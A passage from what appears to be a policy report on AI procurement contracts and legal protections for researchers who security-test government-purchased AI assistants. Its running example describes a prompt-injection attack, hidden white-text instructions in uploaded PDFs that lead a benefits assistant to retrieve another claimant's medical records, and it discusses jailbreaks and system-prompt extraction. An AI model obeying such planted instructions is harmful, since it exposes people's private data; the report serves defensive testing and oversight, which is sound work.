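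The June draft also required contractors to give 30 days' warning of planned changes, such as a new model or weaker data protection. The Coalition replied that a contractor cannot warn of changes its supplier never mentions, and asked GSA to require only reasonable efforts. According to Zava, the final clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on a third party's notice that it is retiring a model. For other replacements, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor.

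That overlap gives the agency time to rerun earlier attacks on the new model. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A contractor that took all five business days to forward the notice would have left the agency 54 days for retesting.

### Suspension and the cost of removal

Both drafts allowed the government to suspend use of the system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final text allows suspension "at any time". This is clearly better for security because an agency with a credible report of an attack can turn the system off without first reproducing the attack or arguing with the contractor about whether a leak is a performance issue.

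Government testing also increases the risk for suppliers, especially as some of the things it may test for are vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use it to exclude companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts (both views reported in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A security test is easier to defend than a test for ideology because it can check a plain fact, such as whether the assistant returned someone else's file.

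Suspending the system protects claimants but does not fix it. The March draft said the government "may" give its test results to the contractor to support repairs. It set no deadline for a fix and did not require a retest. The agency's power to stop using the system puts pressure on the contractor, but that power weakens once staff depend on the assistant and no replacement is ready.

Decommissioning costs are the expenses of taking a system out of service. The March draft required the contractor to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, without a cap, if the agency terminated the contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles. The June revision added written notice and a chance to fix the breach, but left the cap blank. The Coalition complained that bidders could not price the risk without knowing the cap. GSA then set the cap at 25 percent of the value of the affected task or delivery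 order, so on a $2 million order the contractor would owe at most $500,000.

In both drafts, this liability depended on the unbiased AI principles, so a contractor that refused to fix the white-text flaw could lose the contract but would not owe these costs. An agency that wants a contractor to owe them for leaving a serious vulnerability unrepaired should say so in its own order.

### Commercial terms and the supply chain

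Software companies' standard terms often forbid customers to probe a product or bypass its safeguards. Without a rule on which terms take precedence, a contractor could cite these to object to an agency's testing. All three versions give the clause priority over conflicting commercial terms. The final text specifies that these include terms a user accepts by clicking a button or simply by using a website.

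This settles matters between the agency and the prime contractor, but the model developer may never have agreed to the clause. If the developer's monitoring system detects 300 hostile documents and closes the prime contractor's account, the agency loses its assistant, though it may have a claim against the prime contractor. The Coalition wanted the clause to override only terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, and wanted contractors not to be liable when a model provider refused to cooperate.

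GSA's March draft made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June revision replaced this with separate flow-down clauses for the companies that develop the model, host it, adapt it and deliver the finished service. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that these duties would reach companies with no direct contract with the government.

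Contractors could show compliance by passing the terms on or by getting a signed statement from each company. The Coalition said large model providers would do neither for individual customers. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

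GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The final flow-down covers subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data. The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors and can show compliance through flow-down terms, signed statements and records of its efforts.

For the benefits assistant, the developer's obligations depend largely on where the model runs. If the prime contractor sends each prompt to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the flow-down should apply. The developer may fall outside it if it never receives the prompts, as can happen when the cloud provider hosts the model or the prime contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer may then have no duty to help with a repair, even though it is best placed to make the model resist hidden instructions.

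Tying obligations to who handles the data makes sense for privacy, the clause's main purpose, but works less well for security flaws, because a developer can create a weakness without ever handling the data that an attacker steals. The Coalition suggested that GSA itself negotiate with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accept its terms. This would be a better way to get permission for testing too, because GSA has far more bargaining power than a contractor working for one benefits agency.

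### Who may test and who may see the results

The March draft gave the right to test to the "Government", which it defined as any body entitled to buy through GSA. It also let "authorized Government personnel and contractors" use the system, so an agency could have hired a security company to run its tests. The right did not extend to outside researchers, and the draft did not authorise research by the public, protect good-faith researchers or require anyone to publish a VDP.

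The June revision limited the government's licence to the purposes in the contract, so an agency planning to hire testers should list security testing among them. In their accounts of the final text, Zava, Will and Wiley describe testing by the government but do not mention outside researchers or a vulnerability disclosure policy. An agency should not assume that the clause gives it the vendor consent it needs under CISA's directive.

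An agency could add its own short term requiring the contractor to consent to good-faith testing under the agency's VDP, accept reports about the system from anyone, and tell the agency about valid ones. The contractor would also have to seek the same consent from its suppliers and disclose any refusal before award. The agency should write this as an extra term instead of editing the testing paragraph, because the March draft let the parties to an order revise several paragraphs by agreement, but not that one.

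The March draft's confidentiality terms would probably not stop an agency from sharing its test results. They prohibited the government from disclosing confidential information "provided by the Contractor" unless the law specifically required it. Test results come from the government's own work, and the draft gave the government ownership of the test data and the system's outputs. The agency could therefore show another agency the hostile PDF and the system's answer to it.

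A full report is harder to share. If it quotes the contractor's design documents to explain the leak, the agency would have to remove those passages before giving it to an outsider. Sharing with CISA should be easier, since an agency could reasonably treat the reporting duty in CISA's directive as a legal requirement. The draft did not require the agency to tell anyone else, so the next buyer of the same assistant might not learn of a weakness the agency had found.

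### The benefits assistant under the clause

Suppose the benefits agency bought its assistant through GSA in November 2026, under the final clause. Before launch, the agency creates two test claimants with invented medical records. A script logs in as the first claimant, uploads 300 PDFs containing hidden instructions and checks whether any answer includes the second claimant's records. The agency needs the contractor's help with accounts and an automated interface, but the test avoids exposing a real person's file.

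If one PDF works, the agency can refuse to launch the assistant and give the contractor that PDF. The final clause should also help find the cause. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of the system's recorded intermediate steps, including the sources it retrieved, through a documented interface. The summary could show that the assistant requested the second claimant's file. Under the clause, such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the engineers can see without one that the lookup tool should have refused the request. If the system cannot produce these records when the agency signs, the contractor may offer an interim method and develop the capability later.

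Suppose all 300 PDFs fail, but after launch an outside researcher succeeds with white text in a format the agency never tried. The clause does not invite the report or protect the researcher. The agency's VDP could do both, but only if the contractor agreed to testing. If the researcher reports to the agency, it can forward the report and suspend document uploads that day. If the researcher instead reports to the contractor and has opened a real claimant's file, the contractor would have 72 hours to alert the agency under the incident notice in the drafts.

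The privacy terms may then hinder triage. The June draft required contractors to prevent their staff from viewing government data during normal operations, and to keep audit logs that did not capture the data itself. These are sensible protections for claimants, but an engineer investigating the leak needs to read the PDF and the answer, and may not be able to identify which instruction worked from a log without the text. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether staff could review data for safety and quality. The final text lets companies that provide security and support see government data as far as the contract requires, which should allow the investigation. The agency should still keep its own copy of the hostile document, because the contractor must delete government data when the contract ends.

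Once the contractor has changed the lookup tool, the agency can add the researcher's PDF to its test set and rerun every test, including after each change of model. This repeated testing may be the most useful thing the clause gives the agency, since it can catch flaws that have returned. Outside researchers are more likely than repeated testing is to find attacks the agency has not thought of.

### Other federal terms and hired auditors

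GSA's clause builds on memorandum M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 instructions on buying AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links the March draft's ban on training with government data to that memo. M-25-22 also directs agencies to provide for continuing testing and monitoring in their AI contracts. GSA's clause turns that general instruction into a right to run particular tests and a duty for the contractor to help. Both provisions concern oversight by the buyer, and an agency can satisfy them without giving outside researchers access.

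Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it through its contracts. The framework is meant to address risks such as data tampering and model theft. It can require contractors to secure their training data, which GSA's tests would not check, but it does not by itself give anyone outside the department permission to test the AI.

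AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

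These auditors are "outside" only because they work for another firm. The company hires them, agrees what they will examine and can give them access to internal records that the public can't see, so an auditor might learn that a developer skipped its own safety tests. An outside researcher has no such access, but doesn't need an invitation to examine a product or a client's approval of the findings. Using an ordinary account, a researcher might find the one document that makes the benefits assistant leak information.

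The Accord could still help the benefits agency if its model comes from one of the six companies, because an auditor may examine a developer that the agency's contract does not cover. But the auditor would have no particular reason to test the prime contractor's lookup tool. The agency should ask for any audit findings that concern its model and keep testing the finished assistant.

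## Contract terms in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Public buyers in the European Union and Australia can use ready-made contract terms for AI. These terms help the buyer check a system but do not invite outside researchers to test it. The British government has published a voluntary security code under which AI companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. From December 2027, an EU law will require software makers to accept vulnerability reports, whoever their customers are. This obligation does not cover most AI that people use through a website.

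### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public buyer can attach to its main contract. The Commission wrote them for a network of public buyers and calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes systems for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. An AI assistant that only answers claimants' questions may fall outside the category, but an agency can still use the clauses.

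The Commission also offers a light version of the model clauses for systems that are not high-risk. The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2023 light version had no default terms on audits or correcting faults. An agency whose assistant handles medical records would do better to start from the high-risk version.

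#### Cybersecurity and testing

Article 8 requires the supplier to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to take the measures listed in Annex H before delivery. Annex H names kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality, but leaves the buyer and supplier to write the measures themselves.

Sanchez-Graells calls article 8 "an empty shell" for this reason. He expects buyers with little expertise to accept whatever suppliers propose, while the few expert buyers could have written similar terms without the model clauses. The example of the benefits assistant supports his view. To prevent the white-text attack, the agency itself would have to write the access check on the lookup tool into Annex H, and nothing in the model clauses would prompt it to.

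Article 2 has more specific testing terms. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and must test it in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. It must also give the buyer a record of the risks, measures and tests.

Thresholds suit language models, but a strict one takes a lot of testing. If the agency allows at most one leak per 1,000 hostile documents, the supplier would need about 3,000 uploads without a leak to be 95 percent confident of meeting that limit, assuming each upload is independent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

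#### Audit and access to information

Under article 20, the supplier must provide all the information needed to show that it complies as soon as the buyer asks. The buyer can also audit the supplier or hire an independent auditor. The supplier must let the auditor interview staff, visit its premises and examine how it manages risk.

The buyer may audit once per calendar year and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the supplier's original assessment and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. A supplier could argue that a routine model update does not qualify. An agency that audited in January and learned of a new kind of attack in March might have to wait until the next January. GSA's clause, by contrast, allows automated tests at any time. Article 20 also covers any "other type of inspection", which could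 include a penetration test, but the agency should name penetration tests in the contract.

The buyer pays for the auditor. It also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit shows a breach. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, which is valuable for security because the next agency to consider the same assistant could learn of its weaknesses.

#### Correcting faults

Article 13 requires the supplier to take corrective action "immediately", and to inform the buyer, if it has reason to think that the system does not conform to the clauses. The duty applies whether or not the buyer raised the problem, so a report from an outside researcher could trigger it. But the duty covers only flaws that breach the clauses, and if Annex H is blank, the supplier could argue that its security was "appropriate" despite the flaw.

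After an audit, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs in its report, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Read literally, the duty to repair covers only breaches of the audit article, because it refers to obligations "under this article". The rest of the article shows that the Commission meant the clauses as a whole, and a buyer can remove the ambiguity by changing two or three words.

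The main contract has to supply the consequences of default, since the model clauses contain no general terms on liability.

#### Whether anyone else may test

The clauses give testing and inspection rights only to the buyer and the people it appoints. They do not require the supplier to publish a vulnerability-disclosure policy, accept reports from the public or consent to outside research.

An optional article lets the buyer publish the system's technical documentation, including test reports and a description of the cybersecurity measures. Publication could help an outside researcher or an attacker understand the benefits assistant, but it would not give the researcher permission to upload the PDF.

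### Disclosure as a duty of the product's maker

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It puts the main duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name.

Article 13 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, requires manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and publication follows by agreement. Annex I also requires a contact address for reports, regular security tests and repairs "without delay".

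Under the European rule, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. A report about one product can therefore lead to a repair in every other product that uses the same component. The US bill on contractors' disclosure policies, H.R. 872, has no such requirement.

These duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report attacks to the authorities took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. In the 15 months between those dates, a manufacturer must tell the authorities about a flaw that criminals are using, but the Act does not yet require it to have a policy for receiving reports from researchers.

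The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or of a severe incident
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

Manufacturers file notifications through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each notification goes to a national incident-response team, which normally shares it with the teams in every other member state where the product is available.

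The 14 days start when a fix becomes available, so they do not limit how long the fix may take. The reporting duty does not cover every serious flaw. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* defines an "actively exploited" vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw shown only by a good-faith researcher's PDF would not meet that definition. If the manufacturer then checked its logs and found that a criminal had used the same technique a month earlier, it would have 24 hours to send the warning.

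#### Which purchased AI systems the Act covers

The Act covers software that the user receives and runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under guidance the Commission adopted in July 2026, software running remotely regularly falls outside the Act's scope. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities enforcing the Act are likely to consult it.

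The Act covers remote processing if a product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed the processing or was responsible for its design. Whether the Act covers the benefits assistant would therefore depend on how the agency bought it.

| What the agency buys | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A website that runs on the supplier's or a cloud provider's servers | Outside |
| Software, including a model, that the agency installs on its own servers | Covered |
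| A mobile app that relies on a server system the supplier designed | App and server system covered |
| A mobile app that relies on a model another company designed and runs | App covered, model service probably outside |

Open-weight models complicate the second case. The Act largely exempts free and open-source software that nobody charges for or otherwise makes money from, so a developer that gave its model away on those terms might have few obligations under it. The supplier that built the model into a paid product would have to check the model and deal with its flaws.

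The Act also applies only to products supplied commercially. It might not cover a free app that the agency published under its own name, although the contractor's sale of the software to the agency could still count as commercial supply. Products made exclusively for defence or national security are exempt.

A separate directive on network security, NIS2, covers hosted services from medium-sized and larger cloud providers, including those that sell software as an online service. It requires these providers to manage their security risks, in part through measures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. But it regulates how a company protects its own systems, and is less specific than the Cyber Resilience Act about what the company must do for a researcher who finds a flaw.

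### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

Article 15 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it applies to high-risk AI whether the user installs it or reaches it online. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The Commission used much the same wording in Annex H of its model clauses.

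The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The EU delayed the duty partly so that technical standards would be ready before companies had to comply.

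A benefits agency that wants this protection in 2026 must therefore put it in the contract. The model clauses would provide it, but they have the weaknesses that Sanchez-Graells identified. Even after 2027, article 15 will not require the supplier to publish a VDP or let outsiders test the system.

Some products will come under both laws. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will generally count as meeting article 15's cybersecurity requirements too. The Commission has indicated that it may publish guidance on how the two laws apply together.

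### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and system operators "shall" publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. They "should" use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems.

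The code defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator is anyone who deploys one, including a company that does so for a customer under contract. For the benefits assistant, the model developer and the prime contractor would each need a VDP. This requirement is broader than the one in H.R. 872, which would probably not cover the model developer. The code probably does not cover a company that only resells other people's models.

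The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's wording on VDPs and independent testers. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

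Several of its other provisions would help with the white-text attack:

- An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs in order to work. A lookup tool with access to every claimant's file would break this rule.
- Developers must tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. Prompt injection is an obvious example.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

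The standard is weaker on repairs. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot, but ETSI sets no deadlines. The independent testers work for the company, like the auditors under the White House accord. The standard only advises developers to share findings with the operators who use their models.

A supplier has to follow these two documents only if a contract or a law requires it. A British agency could require compliance with EN 304 223 in its contract and change "should" to "must" for independent testing. It could base its requests for evidence on TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity. Under EN 304 223, operators must investigate any external provider they use and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. Their cloud contracts should also support compliance.

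### Australia's model clauses and contract template

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which helps government bodies buy technology, published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The clauses are not mandatory (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025, *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*). Agencies can use them in contracts under the government's digital marketplace or adapt them for other agreements.

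The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also provides a complete contract, the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, for AI that runs on the seller's or another company's cloud. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out this kind of system. The template has two sets of AI clauses. The first is for off-the-shelf systems, where the buyer makes and monitors any refinements. The second is for bespoke systems and those that come with professional services, where the seller does that work. An agency that chose the first set for the benefits assistant would have to watch for any weaknesses its own changes introduced.

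The template requires the seller to permit audits. It also has clauses on reporting incidents and securing the supply chain, and a "circuit breaker" clause for intervening in the AI system or disengaging it. The specific clauses on testing the AI system are optional in both sets, as is the one on auditing the seller's AI records. The DTA lets buyers decide which optional clauses they need, so an agency could sign a contract without the testing terms.

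Under the contract, the seller must provide and carry out a "cure plan" for a performance issue. Other clauses cover service credits and termination for fault. No price is payable after certain security incidents, which gives the seller a direct financial reason to prevent leaks. The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, also describes separate model clauses on cyber insurance, digital security and data protection, which the DTA developed with its help (AGS).

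The template has no separate clause on VDPs or outside researchers, but a buyer could add one under item 10 of the contract details, where the parties record additional terms. The seller could not then override it with terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree", because the template makes such terms unenforceable. That rule covers terms the seller tries to apply, so, like GSA's clause, it would not bind a model developer that never agreed to it.

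### Duties set by law and duties set by contract

| | EU model clauses | Cyber Resilience Act | UK code and ETSI standard | Australian template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Supplier, buyer and buyer's auditor | Manufacturer must test; outsiders get no permission | Developers and operators, preferably with independent testers | Buyer may audit; AI testing terms are optional |
| Who must accept outside reports | Nobody expressly | Manufacturer, from 11 December 2027 | Developers and operators that follow the code | No separate clause |
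| Deadline for a fix | "Immediately", or by a date the buyer sets after an audit | "Without delay" | None | No standard number of days; cure plan for performance issues |
| Result of a breach | Default, with remedies in the main contract | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Nothing unless a contract adds it | Cure plan, service credits or termination |

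Of the four, only the Cyber Resilience Act will apply without any action by the buyer. A village council that buys a covered product will get the same disclosure policy as a national ministry. If the model is itself a covered product, its developer will owe the disclosure duty even to agencies it has never dealt with.

Duties under product law can also outlast a contract. The EU model clauses bind the supplier until the agreement ends, while the Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. An agency that keeps using the software after a two-year contract ends would still benefit from the manufacturer's duty.

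A contract can also cover a hosted website, set a repair deadline in days, and let the agency withhold payment or end the agreement. Under product law, the agency has to persuade a regulator to act, and the regulator may have more urgent cases. For the benefits assistant, which claimants reach through a website, the contract will remain the more important tool even after December 2027.

Article 5 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets governments set stricter security requirements for what they buy, if these are necessary and proportionate. It also requires member states to ensure that agencies buying covered products consider how well the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. An agency buying a hosted assistant could copy the Act's main duties into the contract, including the duties to have a disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities and report flaws to the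 makers of components.

The contract would still need to give researchers permission to test, because a duty to accept vulnerability reports does not include that permission. Researchers who test without it may be at legal risk under European and British computer-misuse laws.

### How far buyers use the model clauses

The EU clauses seem to have influence beyond government. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a contributed article, describes them as fast becoming a source of best practice for private AI contracts. This is a practitioner's impression about private companies, so it is weak evidence of what public agencies sign. Dawson and colleagues similarly predicted that other customers would follow parts of the Australian clauses.

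Agencies are more likely to use AI clauses under Australia's approach because the DTA's template already includes them. In Europe the buyer has to find the schedule, attach it to a separate contract and fill in the annexes. Counting the contracts that include the schedule would overstate its effect on security, since an agency can attach it and leave Annex H as the Commission wrote it. A better measure would be the number of signed contracts with specific security measures in that annex.

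## Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers who test a purchased AI system risk prosecution, lawsuits and losing the accounts they work with. A contract clause can remove much of this risk, but only for systems whose owners have agreed to it.

| Risk to the researcher | Who decides | What a contract clause can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for computer crime | Federal or state prosecutors | Make the access authorised, which undercuts the charge, though it cannot bind prosecutors |
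| Lawsuit over unauthorised access | Any company whose system the test reached | Prevent suits by companies that agree to it |
| Lawsuit over bypassing a digital lock on software | The software's owner | Waive the claim |
| Claim for breach of terms of service | The company that set the terms | Waive the terms for testing |
| Suspended account | The company that runs the service | Limit suspensions and require reinstatement |
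| Complaint from a person whose data the researcher saw | That person | Very little |

### Computer-crime law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually if the access cost them at least $5,000 in a year. Investigation costs count towards that sum, so a company that hired consultants to trace a leak could easily reach it.

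In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may enter a part of a computer or may not. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

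The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, limits when federal prosecutors may bring charges under the act. Since May 2022, they may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the person knowingly entered one that was closed to them. Breaking the terms of service of a public website is not enough. Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research, which means testing solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer.

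The white-text attack on the benefits assistant would be an awkward case under this policy. Prosecutors may still charge a person who is allowed to use only their own account but gets into someone else's, which is the manual's own example. The researcher could argue that the lookup tool had no access barrier, since it returned any file on request, but the Department says access can be illegal even if a protective measure didn't work. The researcher would probably have to rely on the good-faith rule, and would have a good case if they opened only one file and reported it that day.

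That rule guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no right to enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and it does not affect civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. A company can also withdraw permission by sending a clear cease-and-desist letter, after which the Department treats further access as unauthorised.

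Permission from the system's owner protects a researcher better, because the crime depends on not having permission. The Department will not charge a person with accessing a system "without authorization" if anyone with the authority to permit that access had done so. A contract clause can give this permission before testing starts.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. Security researchers already have one, but it requires them to work on a lawfully acquired device or with authorisation from the system's owner or operator. The benefits assistant runs on other people's servers, so the researcher would again need permission.

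AI researchers asked for a separate exemption for "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for biased or harmful outputs. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. But the Register's reasoning helps researchers, because she found that their usual methods probably do not violate section 1201 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

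A measure controls access under the statute only if, in ordinary operation, a user must apply information, a process or a treatment to get in, as with a password. The guardrails on a language model, such as filters and training to refuse certain requests, do not meet this test because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. A jailbreak prompt, which is worded to draw out something the model was trained to refuse, is processed like any other prompt. The Register therefore saw no circumvention by the researcher. She took the same view of opening a new account after a ban and of working around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

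The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers' request. It agreed with the Register about accounts and speed limits but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would be circumvention. Researchers who test for prompt leaks therefore have less legal certainty than those who test whether the benefits assistant returns the wrong file.

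The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study, researchers cut short their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. They did not mention copyright law as an obstacle. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register's conclusion that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms".

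The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers can now cite this reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201. But they still have no exemption, and breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The next decision in the three-year cycle is due in October 2027.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

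A company that dislikes a researcher's work can close their account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers. It found that the terms of popular systems prohibited many common research methods, including jailbreaks, and let the companies close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

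Account suspensions are better documented than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers involved, but one case is public. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was testing whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. A ban could do more damage to a researcher whose other work depends on the same account.

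Suspensions also affect what people choose to study. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or testing text instead of the tools connected to a model, because they did not know how companies would react. The paper acknowledges that its sample left out people whom the risks had deterred altogether. If this pattern is common, it is bad for the benefits agency, because its most serious flaw is in a connected tool.

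### Whose permission counts

An agency can authorise tests only of what it controls. In the benefits example, the researcher with the white-text PDF deals directly with only two of the four parties, the agency and the prime contractor. The agency can permit access to test records and promise not to recommend prosecution. The prime contractor can permit attacks on the upload page and the lookup tool, and can waive the portal's terms of use if it set them.

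The PDF's text reaches the model developer through the prime contractor's account, so the researcher may never have accepted the developer's terms. If so, the developer would struggle to sue the researcher for breach of contract. It could still close the prime contractor's account, as it could during the agency's own tests.

A careful researcher might rehearse the attack through their own account with the developer to avoid affecting real claims. Doing so exposes them to more legal risk, because they have accepted the developer's terms, which the agency cannot waive.

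The cloud provider becomes involved if the assistant reveals a password for the cloud account and the researcher uses it to look around. In its VDP, the agency should instruct researchers to report such a password without trying it.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, acknowledges this limit in its own bug bounty, telling researchers that it "cannot bind any third party" and will not defend or compensate them if one sues. However, if a report affects another company, GitHub shares the technical content only after that company promises in writing not to sue the researcher or call the police. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

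An agency could handle reports in the same way, but a developer that refused to make the promise might not learn of a dangerous flaw. The agency should therefore get the promise before it signs the contract, when no claimants are waiting for a repair.

#### When the researcher sees a claimant's file

Even if the agency and its contractors permit the test, the PDF could cause the system to reveal a claimant's medical history. That claimant never agreed to the test, and neither the agency nor the prime contractor can waive the claimant's rights.

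Longpre and colleagues propose that a researcher in this position should stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data. The agency does not need the medical history to find the flaw. The researcher can keep the hostile PDF, the time of the upload and the claim number, which the agency can use to look for the request in its own records and repeat the attack on an invented claimant.

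The agency then has to decide whether the researcher's access was a data breach that it must report. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, guidance from a company that runs disclosure programmes for others, says that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws. Even so, the agency should keep investigating, because someone else may have used the same white-text method to obtain the file earlier without telling anyone.

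The agency could avoid much of the problem by letting researchers use the invented claimants from its own tests. Researchers should not invent their own, because lying on a benefits application can be a crime whatever the reason.

### The safe-harbour proposal and its adoption

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to voluntarily offer two kinds, one to protect researchers from lawsuits and one to protect them from having their accounts suspended.

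Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up claims under the DMCA and waive conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers in advance, so that the company did not select them itself.

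Both promises would cover any flaw in an AI system, including offensive or false outputs that existing security policies left out. Researchers would have to stay within scope, avoid harming users and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal was also meant to stop companies from being the only judges of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. The proposal cannot prevent criminal prosecution, and the paper recommends government guidelines or legislation to address that risk.

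In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The paper described the scope as still somewhat unclear.

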